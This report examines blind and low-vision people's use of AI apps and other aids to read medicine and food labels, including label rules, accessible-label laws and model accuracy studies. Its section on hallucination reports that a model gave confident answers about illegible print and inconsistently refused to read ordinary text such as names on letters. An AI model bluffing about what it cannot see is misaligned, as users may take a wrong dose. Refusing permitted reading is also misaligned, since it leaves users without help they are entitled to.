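# Blind people's use of AI to read medicine labels: errors, reliance and warnings

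## Medicine labels and the tools that read them aloud

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people cannot read ordinary print by sight, or can do so only with magnification or difficulty. Many of them now read packages with an AI reading aid, a consumer app or device that reads or describes what a camera captures. For example, someone might have two boxes of tablets from the same maker, with identical cardboard and blister strips, one holding 100 mg tablets and the other 200 mg. They photograph one box with a phone and ask which it is and how many to take. The dose they take then depends on whether the aid reads out a few printed characters correctly.

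In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people a photo-and-chat app for two weeks each in late 2024 and collected 551 diary entries. Participants used the app to identify medications, confirm dosages and check food for allergens. The errors the researchers found included confusing 100 mg with 200 mg.

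### What a package has to state

In the United States, pharmacies put their own labels on prescription medicines. The U.S. Pharmacopeial Convention's *Prescription Container Labeling*, a standard for those labels, reserves the top for the patient's name, the drug name (generic and brand, spelled out in full), the strength and the directions. Strength is the amount of drug in one unit, such as 100 mg per tablet; the directions are how much to take and how often. The standard places the pharmacy's phone number, the prescriber, the fill date, the refills, the quantity and the expiry date lower down, where they do not distract. The law determines what a pharmacy must print. Texas law, as published on FindLaw, requires the patient's name, instructions for use, the pharmacy's details, the prescriber, the date and the quantity.

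The standard also specifies that directions should read "Take 2 tablets in the morning and 2 tablets in the evening", not "twice daily". This wording is clearer for patients, but it splits the dose across two numbers and two times of day, so a reading that stops halfway still sounds like a complete sentence. Patients can also misunderstand a label that is read correctly. In studies that the U.S. Pharmacopeial Convention cites, 46% of patients misunderstood at least one dosage instruction and 56% misunderstood at least one of the extra warnings.

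Federal rules in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, require the manufacturer's package for a prescription drug to list the "recommended or usual dosage", the quantity of each active ingredient, and the route of administration if the drug is not for swallowing. The usual dosage may differ from what the doctor prescribed. If a pharmacy sticks its label on the manufacturer's carton, the box can therefore show two dosages, only one of which was prescribed for the patient.

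*The Over-the-Counter Drug Facts Label*, published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that the agency requires the same information in the same order on all over-the-counter (non-prescription) medicines: the active ingredients with the amount in each unit, the purpose, the uses, the warnings, the directions, and other information, including storage and inactive ingredients. The fixed order helps listeners, who can learn that the directions come after the warnings. The package also gives an expiry date where one applies. If it has none, the FDA advises treating the medicine as expired three years after purchase.

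A medicine's brand name is a poor guide to its ingredients. Many over-the-counter medicines have similar brand names but different active ingredients, and makers change their formulas. Medicines with different names can also contain the same drug. The consumer guide *Over-The-Counter (OTC) Medicines* gives the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which can be in both a prescription painkiller and a cold remedy. Someone who hears only the two brand names has no reason to suspect that taking both could mean a double dose.

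Food labels follow different rules from medicine labels, and those rules vary by country. In the United States, according to FDA's *Have Food Allergies?*, the law names nine major allergens: milk, egg, fish, crustacean shellfish, tree nuts, wheat, peanuts, soybeans and sesame. The maker must name the source of each one at least once, either in parentheses after an ingredient, as in "whey (milk)", or in a "Contains" statement next to the ingredient list. A product with whey and casein, both milk proteins, may have the word "milk" after only one of them, so a photograph that cuts off that line leaves out the word.

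The United Kingdom's allergen list has 14 entries, including celery, mustard and lupin. The Food Standards Agency's *Allergen labelling for food manufacturers* requires food manufacturers to emphasise an allergen every time it appears in the ingredients, for example with bold type, a contrasting colour or underlining. An app that reads out only the words omits this emphasis. The agency also lets manufacturers print a pointer such as "for allergens, see ingredients in bold", which does not help someone who hears the whole list in the same tone.

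A "Contains" statement covers ingredients, while "may contain peanuts" warns of traces from shared equipment. In the United States this warning is voluntary, and according to FDA's *Food Allergies*, the agency has not set a threshold for any allergen below which a reaction is unlikely. British guidance allows the warning only after a thorough risk assessment. In July 2026 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body of two United Nations agencies, adopted similar guidelines, as Farming News reported in *Global food safety standards body Codex adopts new guidance*. Codex texts are also voluntary, so the wording will keep varying between products.

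With these formats, one line of print is enough to show that a product contains an allergen, so an app that has seen only half the panel can correctly report one. It cannot correctly report that there is none without the whole ingredient list, because a US package can contain milk without having a "Contains" statement. Even the whole list does not rule out traces.

Misreading some fields on a label can cause injury, while misreading others rarely does. A wrong drug name or active ingredient can lead someone to take the wrong medicine, or the same one twice. If the strength is wrong, a listener can follow the directions exactly and still take the wrong dose, since two 200 mg tablets contain twice as much as two 100 mg tablets. Someone who doesn't hear a warning may miss an interaction with another drug, and someone who doesn't hear the route may swallow a skin lotion. The patient's name matters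 as much in a shared household, where it may be the only difference between two people's bottles. A missed allergen can lead to anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can kill. The U.S. Pharmacopeial Convention counts the expiry date among the less critical fields, which seems fair, although a misread year can lead someone to keep using an old medicine. A wrong lot number or pharmacy address does no harm to someone about to take a tablet.

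### Three kinds of help

Optical character recognition (OCR) is software that turns the letters in an image into digital text without composing an answer. Google Design's *Evolving Lookout* lists two OCR modes in Google's Lookout app, one that reads out text in the image and one that scans full pages. The user holds the phone over the box and listens. With the two boxes in the drawer, the speech may well begin with the brand name and a slogan, which are identical on both. OCR doesn't select which text matters, so the user has to wait for the strength and recognise it.

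Lookout also has a food mode that scans a product's barcode and looks it up in a database, which held about two million products in 2020, according to The National. This avoids the problem of reading small print, but the information comes from the database rather than the package. The two may differ because manufacturers can change ingredients.

A vision-language model (VLM), called a "multimodal large language model" in some papers, is an AI model that takes an image and text and writes text about them. Be My AI, from the company Be My Eyes, is a typical app that uses a VLM, though the company tells users not to use it for medicines. According to the Be My Eyes help page, the user takes a picture, the app sends it to OpenAI's model over the internet, and a description comes back. The user can then choose "Ask More" to type questions or add more pictures. If the picture is out of focus or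 off centre, the app is supposed to ask for another.

The owner of the two boxes can therefore ask "Is this the 100 or the 200?" and get one sentence back. It is useful to have the model select the relevant detail, but also dangerous, because the user hears the model's sentence instead of the printed text. The model does not always select well, either. Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand*, reported on a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users lengthy answers instead of the detail they needed. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can do the same job, although they were not designed for blind users. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 BLV people who use AI for image descriptions, asking about both accessibility tools and general chatbots. Be My AI was the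 accessibility tool they used most for identifying products.

A human visual interpreter is a volunteer or paid worker who looks through the user's camera and describes what it shows. Be My Eyes connects callers with volunteers, and the company Aira with trained interpreters, both over live video. The main difference in use is that a person can tell the user to turn the box over, move it a bit to the left or hold it still. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note drawbacks in availability, training and privacy. According to Meta's *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses*, a volunteer on a call through the company's glasses cannot zoom in on the video but can take a still picture and enlarge it. That may be the only way for the volunteer to read the small print on a medicine box.

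Many products combine these kinds of help. Lookout has separate modes for OCR, barcodes and a VLM, and Be My AI has a button that calls a volunteer. So "I checked it with the app" can mean different things depending on which mode was open.

### From VizWiz to smart glasses

Remote help came first. In 2010 Jeffrey Bigham and colleagues presented VizWiz, which let blind people send a photograph and a question from a phone to sighted people online. Answers often came late, and each exchange allowed only one photo and one question, so anyone who took a bad picture had to start again. Be My Eyes and Aira later replaced the single photo with live video. Researchers have continued to use the VizWiz pictures, and Garg and colleagues built their test set of 1,859 product images from them.

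Later apps worked without a human helper. TapTapSee and Microsoft's Seeing AI were among the first to offer object recognition and text reading on demand. The App Store link on the Seeing AI page lists a release date of July 2017. Early versions of the apps produced a caption or some text, but users could not ask questions about it.

That changed in 2023, when Be My Eyes introduced Be My AI, built on a model from OpenAI. Seeing AI also added a vision-language model. In 2024, Google updated Lookout so that users could ask questions about pictures and get answers from its Gemini model. In 2025, *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* announced the same feature for TalkBack, the screen reader built into Android phones.

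Microsoft still offered Seeing AI for free in August 2026. In July 2026, Google still listed Lookout and was recruiting testers for a "Visual Interpreter" that it is developing with Aira. Newer products mostly use a running camera instead of a single photograph. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) describes ScribeMe, an app for phones and Meta's glasses with thousands of users in 140 countries. Guided Vision, a feature of Google's live voice assistant, arrived on 1 September 2026 and was covered in Android Authority's *Google's Guided Vision turns Gemini Live into a real-world visual guide* (2026). Makers now advertise package reading, at least for food. Google's own description of Guided Vision, which a user posted on the AppleVis forum, lists "reading fine print on a food label" as a use, with spoken feedback when the object is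 out of line with the camera.

### Hallucination, omission and abstention

A misreading is any wrong account of a label. One kind is a hallucination, which is content in an answer that the image does not support. For example, the photograph may show only the name and strength on the front of the box, but the app adds "take one tablet twice a day". Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also count a swapped number as a hallucination, such as when the app reads 100 mg as 200 mg, because the number it gives is not in the photograph. A swapped number is harder to catch because everything around it is right.

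An omission is information on the label that is relevant to the question but missing from the answer. For example, an app asked about nuts might read the ingredients correctly but omit "may contain peanuts" at the end. In the diary study, such answers counted as "partially correct", which is reasonable for a restaurant menu but too lenient for an allergen list. Missing information, such as brand names and ingredients, was the most frequent error in Garg and colleagues' survey.

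A model abstains when it responds that it cannot or will not answer. If glare covers the strength on a medicine box, the best reply is "I can't read the number, please take another photo." The app in the diary study ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and most of its refusals to read text came when the model treated the content as sensitive. It did this inconsistently, refusing to read names and addresses on letters for some participants but reading out medical labels with full names for others. When the print was illegible and it should have abstained, it gave confident-sounding answers.

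Reliance means acting on an answer, in this case by taking the tablet. It becomes overreliance when the answer is less dependable than the user thinks. Verification means checking the answer another way, such as by touch, using a second app, scanning a barcode or asking a person. Touch can't distinguish two boxes that feel the same unless someone has marked one of them.

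## Labels that speak or can be felt, and the laws that require them

An accessible label provides its content through speech, braille, large print or a scannable code. The pharmacist or manufacturer supplies the text, so nobody has to read it from a photograph. If both had full accessible labels, the owner of the 100 mg and 200 mg boxes could tell them apart by sound or touch. Talking labels have existed for more than 20 years, but few prescriptions carry one, and the laws on accessible labels don't cover much of what people take.

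### Radio tags, braille, large print and codes

The leading talking label in the United States is ScripTalk, from En-Vision America. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Assessment of Audible Prescription Drug Labels* (2025) describes how it works. The patient asks the pharmacy for talking labels and fills in a form, and En-Vision America lends a reading device or explains its free phone app. For each prescription, the pharmacist stores the label's text on a sticker with a radio-frequency identification (RFID) chip, which a device can read at close range. The pharmacist puts the sticker on the container rather than the cap, because people mix up caps. At home, the patient puts the bottle on the reader or against the phone, and a synthetic voice reads the text. The pharmacy chain CVS has its own version, Spoken Rx.

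The app has two buttons, according to *Talking Labels Aid the Blind with Prescriptions*, a guide from AARP, the US organisation for older people. "Full Scan" reads everything on the tag, while "Quick Scan" reads only the drug's name and dosage, so someone who always uses "Quick Scan" never hears the warnings. The user may have to move the bottle around before the phone detects the tag, and needs some skill with the phone's accessibility features to open the app.

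Most of the possible failures happen at the pharmacy. All CVS stores in Minnesota have the equipment, but a company representative told the Minnesota Department of Health that a pharmacist at one store might not know where the supplies are. A tag can also be incomplete. For *Prescription Drug Labels* (2016), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked pharmacy companies what their accessible labels contained. Two of four mail-order operators and two of four chains left out the extra warnings that pharmacists add at their discretion. If the pharmacist encodes the wrong text, the voice will read it as fluently as the correct text.

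Walgreens, another chain, uses a simpler device that attaches to the bottom of the bottle. The pharmacist records the directions on it, and the patient presses a button to hear them. The recording can last up to 30 seconds, which is short for a medicine with several warnings.

Braille labels need more preparation. The U.S. Access Board, the federal accessibility agency, recommends in *Prescription Drug Container Labels* that pharmacies emboss braille on transparent material, so the print underneath stays legible, and never fold the label. A pharmacy with few requests can get braille labels from a better-equipped one. Two pharmacy chains told GAO that ordering an accessible label by mail could take up to 72 hours, which is too long to wait for an antibiotic. Pharmacists who don't read braille can't check the labels, and one damaged or missing dot can change the meaning completely, according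 to *Pharmaceutical packaging and labelling for blind and partially sighted people* in the trade journal PharmTech.

Large print is the easiest format for a pharmacist to check, but it helps only people with enough sight to read it. The U.S. Access Board recommends 18-point bold type with wide line spacing, and four chains told GAO they had trouble fitting all the required text on small containers. One solution is a booklet attached to the bottle. Three of the nine chains that GAO contacted offered only a separate sheet, which could easily end up beside the wrong bottle.

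A pharmacist can also put the label's text into a QR code, which the patient scans with a phone. The phone can then read the text aloud, enlarge it or send it to an electronic braille display, which makes the codes useful to people who are both deaf and blind. This only works if the pharmacy has made a code and the sticker is undamaged.

Tactile markers are the simplest aid and contain the least information. One example is a 3D-printed ring for the neck of an eye-drop bottle, with one, two or three raised shapes for the number of daily doses. A rubber band around one of two boxes lets the user tell them apart. Someone has to attach the marker to the right container and explain it, and the user still can't learn the expiry date or the warnings from it.

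### What seven studies measured

In *Interventions to improve the safe and effective use of medicines*, Habibullah, AlHammoud and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of anything that helps visually impaired patients with their medicines. Seven studies qualified out of the 2,112 records they found.

| Aid and country | Participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app that recognises eye-drop bottles and speaks the drug's name (US) | 68 clinic patients | Odds of a correct identification 12 times as high as without the app; share finding the task easy rose from 35.7% to 90% |
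| Ring with raised shapes for eye-drop bottles (US) | 46 | 92.3% correct by touch; 88.5% satisfied |
| PocketMed, a QR code made by the pharmacist (India) | 10 blind, 20 with low vision | All found it very easy to use |
| Prescriptions in braille (India) | 100 braille readers | Share taking medicines on their own rose from 21% to 93%; errors fell from 46.2% to 5% |
| MyPills, an app that scans barcodes (Switzerland) | 2 blind, 4 sighted | Testers found it clear and very useful |
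| ScripTalk (US) | 84 veterans with low vision, 16 controls | No significant fall in hospital admissions from ScripTalk alone |
| Ru Tan Ya', an app with voice search and reminders (Thailand) | 60 outpatients | More confidence in medicine information, but serious trouble with voice search |

Only the braille and ScripTalk studies measured what people took or what happened to them afterwards. The others covered identification, ease of use and attitudes. The braille study found a large improvement, but everyone in it already read braille, and Habibullah and colleagues judged that its design did not account for other possible causes. In the ScripTalk study, veterans who also used a pillbox averaged 1.46 hospital admissions, compared with 2.14 for those who used ScripTalk without a pillbox. The combination may work, or people who fill a pillbox may be more careful anyway.

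The eye-drop app comes closest to today's AI reading aids, and its study was the only one of the four interventional studies with a control group. But the app does much less than a VLM. It recognises bottles of glaucoma medicine and gives the name, so it cannot misstate the directions. None of the seven studies compared an accessible label with a VLM reading the same bottle, which is the comparison that would matter most to someone choosing between the two.

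En-Vision America, which sells ScripTalk talking labels, commissioned a survey on whether such labels prevent mix-ups. According to Drug Store News' *ScripTalk survey*, 25.2% of users reported having taken the wrong medicine or dosage before they had ScripTalk. This is weak evidence because it relies on customers' memories and comes from the seller.

### Managing without an accessible label

Most of what is known about how people manage without these labels comes from interviews and small surveys. Kentab, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and Facilitators to Medicines Use in Patients With Vision Impairment*, interviewed 30 patients in Saudi Arabia, 12 of them together with a caregiver. All the patients took at least three medicines regularly. Those with some sight identified medicines by shape and colour, and others by touch. One woman told two eye drops apart by their bottles, one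 short and wide and the other short and narrow. People made their own marks on packs, kept medicines in separate bags and counted the clicks of an insulin pen. Families filled pill organisers, some of them homemade.

These methods depend on the package staying the same. When the pharmacist dispensed another brand, the familiar shape or colour was gone. Expiry dates were also a problem, and one patient took an expired medicine and did worse as a result. All the patients needed some help from family, including those who had described themselves as independent. Younger patients used their phone's camera, voice commands and alarms. Only three of the 30 patients knew braille.

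Reading braille was more common in *Pharmaceutical Services for Visually Impaired Patients* (Alkhoshaiban, Alolayan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 31 patients contacted through a charity for visually impaired people. Sixteen could read braille, but only three said that braille packaging helped them use their medicines. The braille on the packs was mostly in English. Saudi Arabia's medicines regulator issued a guideline in 2023 requiring Arabic braille, but it had not yet been put into practice when the survey was published. Six of the 31 patients had at some point taken the wrong medicine.

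The same researchers surveyed 152 pharmacists, of whom 80.3% said they explained prescription medicines to the family or caregiver. That suits some patients, but it leaves them dependent on what a relative remembers, and the pharmacist may never learn which format the patient would prefer. In Kentab and colleagues' interviews, patients often did not tell the pharmacist about their sight because they assumed the pharmacist knew or thought it was none of the pharmacist's business.

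### What the law requires

The European Union's rule applies to the manufacturer's package. Article 56a of Directive 2001/83/EC requires the name of a medicine "in Braille format on the packaging". The company must also provide the leaflet in formats suitable for blind and partially sighted people when patients' organisations ask for it. The article doesn't distinguish prescription from over-the-counter medicines, so it is broader than any of the American rules below.

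The braille also gives much less information. Article 56a does not require braille for the directions, warnings or expiry date, and it does not cover the dose a doctor has prescribed for a particular patient. It is less clear whether the braille must include the strength. Article 56a mentions only the name, "as referred to in Article 54", whereas PharmTech's list of required braille also includes the medicine's strength and form. The strength matters most for the two boxes, because braille with the name alone would feel identical on both.

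British law has a similar rule, regulation 259 in *Packaging and leaflets*, but it requires the company to supply the accessible leaflet on request and does not mention patients' organisations. The future form of the EU rule depends on a wider reform. In a resolution, the European Parliament (2024) gave its first-reading position on a directive that would replace the whole 2001 code.

The United States has federal guidance on accessible labels, and some states have legal requirements. A 2012 law required the U.S. Access Board to convene a working group, half from consumer organisations and half from industry, to write best practices for pharmacies. *Section 904 of the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act*, reproduced by the Board, states that these practices "shall not confer any rights or impose any obligations" and leaves existing rights under disability law unchanged.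 The group published 34 practices in 2013. It recommended that pharmacies offer audible, braille and large-print labels at no extra charge and within the usual waiting time, and that these labels contain everything required on the printed one, in the same order.

Three years later GAO found that voluntary practices had changed little. Each month, one mail-order operator dispensed about 21,000 of its 11.5 million prescriptions with accessible labels, and one chain about 240 of its 6.5 million, roughly one in 27,000. Of 18 individual pharmacies, seven first heard of the best practices when GAO contacted them. GAO's only recommendation concerned the campaign to publicise the practices, and GAO has since closed it as implemented.

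States have gone further. According to the National Federation of the Blind's magazine, Braille Monitor (2023), Nevada passed the first law on accessible prescription labels in 2017 and Oregon the second in 2019. By April 2025 the Minnesota Department of Health counted 11 states with such laws. They differ in who chooses the format:

- In California, under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 4076.8* (2026), a pharmacy must provide a free audible, large-print or braille label, appropriate to the person's disability and language, to anyone who identifies as blind, having low vision or otherwise print disabled.
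- Colorado's duty, as CounselStack publishes it, began on 1 July 2025. The patient chooses between an electronic label, a free reader, braille or large print, and any other method the law allows.
- Minnesota has required all pharmacies since 1 January 2026 to be able to provide large print or braille. Minnesota Legislature's *Label of Prescription Drug Containers* (2025) leaves talking labels optional.
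- Iowa's governor signed Iowa Legislature's *House File 2585* (2026) in May 2026. The state's pharmacy board must adopt rules that secure access on request by 1 January 2027.

Minnesota left out talking labels because lawmakers doubted that every pharmacy could provide them. The Department of Health then surveyed pharmacies, and 341 of the 863 outpatient pharmacies that responded already offered them. All of the in-state pharmacies that offered them belonged to large chains or health systems. Setting up the service cost about $4,000 on average, although one small pharmacy had received a quote of $20,000, and most pharmacies had only one vendor to buy from.

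These duties generally begin when a patient asks for an accessible label, or at least tells the pharmacy they have trouble reading ordinary ones. Patients like those in Kentab and colleagues' study, who don't mention their sight, would get an ordinary bottle. Minnesota's law partly addresses this, because a pharmacy that knows a patient has trouble reading labels must tell that patient about the accessible ones.

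### Over-the-counter medicines and food

The federal best practices and the state laws apply only to prescription drugs and to the label that the pharmacist attaches. Painkillers from a supermarket shelf have no pharmacist's label for a radio tag to duplicate. Eric Bridges, then head of the American Council of the Blind, told AARP that over-the-counter medicines had been the hardest part of the council's campaign, which had put prescription drugs first. Touch is little help once the pills are out of the packet. Neva Fairchild of the American Foundation for the Blind told AARP that ibuprofen, iron and allergy pills feel remarkably alike.

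A blind buyer in Europe can read the medicine's name on the box by touch. They need the leaflet in another format, help from another person, or a phone to find out how many tablets to take or whether a cold remedy contains paracetamol.

None of these laws covers food. Unless a barcode lookup finds the product, taking a photograph is the only way for a blind person to read the packet without another person's help. The same is true of a prescription from a pharmacy that has no accessible labels, or a relative's medicine in the same cupboard.

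### Whether apps weaken the case for labels

AI reading aids could make it harder to win accessible labels. Pharmacies already cite low demand as a reason for not offering them. Five chains and four individual pharmacies told GAO that they had few or no requests, and a pharmacy in Minnesota had enrolled about five patients in its first year with ScripTalk. If blind people read their bottles with a free app, they will request accessible labels even less often, and a legislator weighing whether to impose a costly duty on struggling pharmacies can cite the app as a reason not to. The Minnesota Department of Health's report to legislators comes close to this argument when it lists Be My Eyes among the alternatives and notes that such apps can read labels on round bottles, without mentioning that the apps can misread them.

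If that happened, responsibility for checking the label would shift as well. A pharmacist must ensure that a prescription label is accurate, and the U.S. Access Board wants accessible versions to go through the same quality checks as print. A blind person who photographs the bottle takes over the checking without being able to see the print.

The reply is that a blind person whose new bottle has no talking label can't wait for one before taking the medicine, and gains nothing by not using an app. Food and most over-the-counter products have no accessible label for an app to replace. Demand for accessible labels was also low before these apps existed. GAO collected its figures in 2016, seven years before Be My AI, and found that many patients did not know which pharmacies offered accessible labels, partly because pharmacies rarely advertised them.

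So far the evidence favors the reply. Minnesota and Colorado passed their laws in 2024 and Iowa in 2026, when AI reading aids were already in wide use. Although the Minnesota report shows interest in cheaper technology, it still recommends that everyone should have labels in their preferred format, including audible ones. The wording of a law also matters. Minnesota requires an accessible label attached to the container, so a pharmacy there would be unlikely to meet its duty by recommending an app. A pharmacy in a state without such a law could recommend an app instead of providing an accessible label.

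The risk is greater for talking labels in Minnesota, which has not yet decided whether to require them. The department has advised legislators to estimate demand first. If they count only requests at pharmacies, they will miss people who use a phone to read their labels because no pharmacist offered them a talking one.

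## Photographing a label without seeing it

A blind person whose medicine has no accessible label has to photograph the printed one without being able to check the picture on the screen. About two-thirds of respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey said taking a good photo was the hardest part of getting a description.

### What the photographer cannot check

The strength may be on one of a carton's six sides and the directions on another, and printed cardboard feels much the same all over. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on understanding text in photographs, interviewed visually impaired people about how they use cameras. It found that packages follow no universal pattern and lack clear features for locating the print by touch. A hint such as "the label is at the bottom" may not help, because blind people orient themselves by touch and by the fixed features of an object. Of the participants with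 total blindness, only one used a camera often, and one had never taken a picture.

Even with the right side of the box facing the phone, the edge of the picture may cut through the text. If it cuts off the first digit of the strength, boxes of 100 mg and 200 mg tablets both show "00 mg". Moving the phone back brings the whole side into view but makes the print smaller. Moving it closer enlarges the print, but if it gets too close, the camera can't focus or the picture cuts off the ends of the lines.

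Garg and colleagues noticed that the models they tested could often read a large brand name in a blurred picture but missed the finer text. Many medicine boxes print the strength smaller than the name, so a model can identify the right drug from a blurred photo without reading the dose reliably. Rotation has a similar effect, and a blind person can't tell by touch that a rectangular box is upside down.

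Light is another problem. Glossy cardboard and foil reflect a lamp as a white patch, which may cover the number the user needs. A person with no light perception may not know whether the lamp is on. *Artificial vision* followed 20 patients with inherited retinal disease who tried the OrCam, a wearable camera that reads print aloud. Fifteen said it read text well in good light, but it was less reliable in dim rooms.

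Some apps give spoken guidance on aiming the camera, which helps with framing more than with other parts of taking the photo. This guidance also can't alert the user that the medicine's strength is on the other side of the box, unless the software has information about what the user is looking for.

### Round bottles

Even a carefully aimed photograph can't capture a label that wraps all the way round a bottle. A pill bottle 4 cm across has a circumference of about 12.6 cm, and a camera facing it captures at most half of that. The print also looks narrower towards the edges. At an angle θ from the middle of the visible side, a letter appears at cos θ times its true width, so at 60 degrees it is half as wide as in the centre. If the software can read letters only down to half width, one picture covers about 4 cm of readable label, a third of the way round. A label that wraps the whole bottle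 then needs at least three pictures, and more if they are to overlap. With only one, the second half of "Take 2 tablets in the morning and 2 tablets in the evening" may be out of view.

Arias Fernandez, Schmoller and colleagues (2022) write in *Assistance for the Visually Impaired* that to read a curved label, OCR needs the whole column of text in the frame, with clear edges and no text hidden or warped by the curve. A Seeing AI user can turn the bottle until the app reads out coherent sentences, a sign that a column is in view. But some columns are too wide for the frame, so the speech never becomes coherent.

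Their prototype joins several photographs instead. The user takes heavily overlapping pictures around the bottle. Software matches points in neighbouring pictures to align them, then merges the pictures into one flat image. A second model marks the columns of text, and OCR reads each column. On a clean scan of a label, the output was 94.6% similar to the original text. Real photographs are harder to read because the bottle's curve still warps the text in each picture, and the prototype did not correct for that before joining them. It also had no feature to help users centre the bottle.

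An older method, which Arias Fernandez and colleagues attribute to Sears and colleagues (2011), runs OCR on each picture and then joins two lines at the longest run of characters they share. This avoids merging images, but it can lose text because medicine directions repeat phrases. For example, a label might read "Take 2 tablets in the morning and 2 tablets in the evening". If the user turns the bottle too far between pictures, one picture might end with "Take 2 tablets in the" and the next might begin with "2 tablets in the evening". The method would join these as "Take 2 tablets in the evening", which omits the morning dose.

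Curved labels are also hard for people to read through a camera. *Human-AI Collaboration for Remote Sighted Assistance* describes text on irregular surfaces such as medicine bottles as extremely challenging for human agents viewing a camera feed, because of distortion and reflected light.

### What 265 medicine photographs showed

Davis, Xie and Gurari (2020), in *Quality of images showing medication packaging from individuals with vision impairments*, examined 265 pictures of medicine packages that people had sent to VizWiz, the app that passed photographs to sighted helpers. Two coders independently judged the pictures in four categories:

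- 46% were legible.
- 40% contained a clear indication of what the user wanted to know.
- 40% had little clutter in the background.
- 5% contained enough information to answer the user's question definitively.

So people, not software, judged whether the labels were legible. An earlier conference abstract by the same team, *Challenges for Blind and Vision Impaired Users* (Davis, Xie and Gurari, 2019), reports that the coders agreed in 85% to 95% of cases. Neither abstract defines a threshold for legibility, such as being able to read every word or only the drug's name. The 46% is best taken as the share of pictures that seemed readable to a sighted person.

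The gap between 46% and 5% matters more for someone about to take a tablet. A photo of the front of a box may be legible but not show the directions. Davis and colleagues list incomplete display of key information among the main difficulties, along with legibility and unclear questions.

The 5% may be a share of all 265 pictures, but only 131 of them came with a question. If so, it amounts to about 13 pictures, or one in ten of those with a question, which is still very low. The conference abstract gives a similar figure, 6%, for pictures with "complete information".

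These pictures are also likely to be old. *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People* (Brady, Morris and colleagues, 2013) covers a year in which 5,329 blind people asked VizWiz 40,748 questions about photographs from their iPhones. Phone cameras have improved since then and would probably produce fewer blurred pictures today, but users can still photograph the wrong side of the box. A conversational app can also ask what the user wants to know, which helps with unclear questions but not when the photograph leaves out the print they need.

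### How image quality affects product identification

Garg and colleagues used VizWiz pictures to measure how much worse a VLM performs on bad photographs. They started with 23,431 images and kept those that contained text and that at least three of five crowdworkers could describe. Four researchers then selected pictures of single products and recorded each product's type, brand and variety. The final set had 729 pictures without quality problems and 1,130 with at least one problem that four or five crowdworkers had flagged.

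Four models described every picture from the same prompt. The researchers read all 7,436 descriptions without knowing which model had written each one. To count as correct, a description had to give the right product, brand and variety. Small spelling mistakes were acceptable, but a major hallucination, such as "12-pack" for a 12-ounce can, made the whole description wrong. On a trial set of 200 descriptions, the four researchers' agreement was 0.859 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

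| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quality problem | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| At least one problem | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
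| Two or more problems | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |

The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 98% on clean pictures, 75% on pictures with a quality problem and 69% on pictures with more than one. Nearly 60% of the low-quality pictures had more than one problem. Rotation alone lowered GPT-4.1's score only slightly, but rotation combined with blur lowered it a lot.

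Small differences in aim could determine whether a model identified a medicine. One picture of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, was blurred and rotated 90 degrees, with half of the "M" outside the frame. All four models failed to identify it. A second picture, also blurred and sideways, showed the whole "M", and three of the four models succeeded. A blind user could not tell which of the two pictures they had taken.

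The wrong answers could also be specific. GPT-4.1 correctly identified a can of kidney beans in a blurred photo, but Gemini described it as sliced strawberries, Llama as tomato soup and Molmo as turkey chili.

Garg and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how each problem separately changed the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Blur cut the odds by 88.3%, bad framing by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%. Accuracy fell by less. For GPT-4.1 and a clean picture with neither a rounded label nor a text panel, the regression estimates odds of about 38 to 1 (97% correct). With blur, the odds fall to about 4.5 to 1 (82% correct).

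Rounded labels had no significant effect on the odds, but the models only had to identify the product. The brand and variety on a can often fit on the part that faces the camera, whereas a line of directions on a pill bottle may continue round the back.

Large panels of text, such as nutrition tables, cut the odds of a correct answer by 43.5%. For GPT-4.1 with a clean picture, this would lower accuracy by only about two percentage points. In badly framed pictures, a text panel helped slightly, perhaps because the extra words helped identify a product whose name was out of view. The evidence on panels is limited, since only 39 of the clean pictures had one.

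None of this measures how well a model reads a dose. A description of a medicine could count as correct without mentioning the directions, and the researchers could not reliably code expiry dates or ingredient lists. One example involves a number like the strength on a box of tablets. A pack of ground beef was clearly marked as 90% lean and 10% fat, but no model identified it correctly, and only Llama picked up that text. An answer about a medicine could similarly get the product right but the strength wrong.

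The accuracy figures probably also overstate the models' performance, because the set left out pictures that most crowdworkers could not describe. More than half of the medicine pictures that Davis and colleagues examined were illegible. However, newer models may handle blur and rotation better than this version of GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, though they still can't read text that is missing from the photograph.

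### Tests of reading devices and apps

In an older experiment, Granquist, Sun and colleagues (2021) found a much larger drop on curved surfaces. Their paper, *Evaluation and Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Vision Aids*, compared Seeing AI with the first OrCam MyEye. Both recognised more than 95% of the text in flat, plain documents, but 13% to 57% of formatted text on curved surfaces. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues summarise the result as 100% of words on flat print and 13% on curved surfaces such as pill bottles, giving only the lower end of the range for curved surfaces. The curved text was also formatted while the flat text was plain, so curvature may not explain the whole difference.

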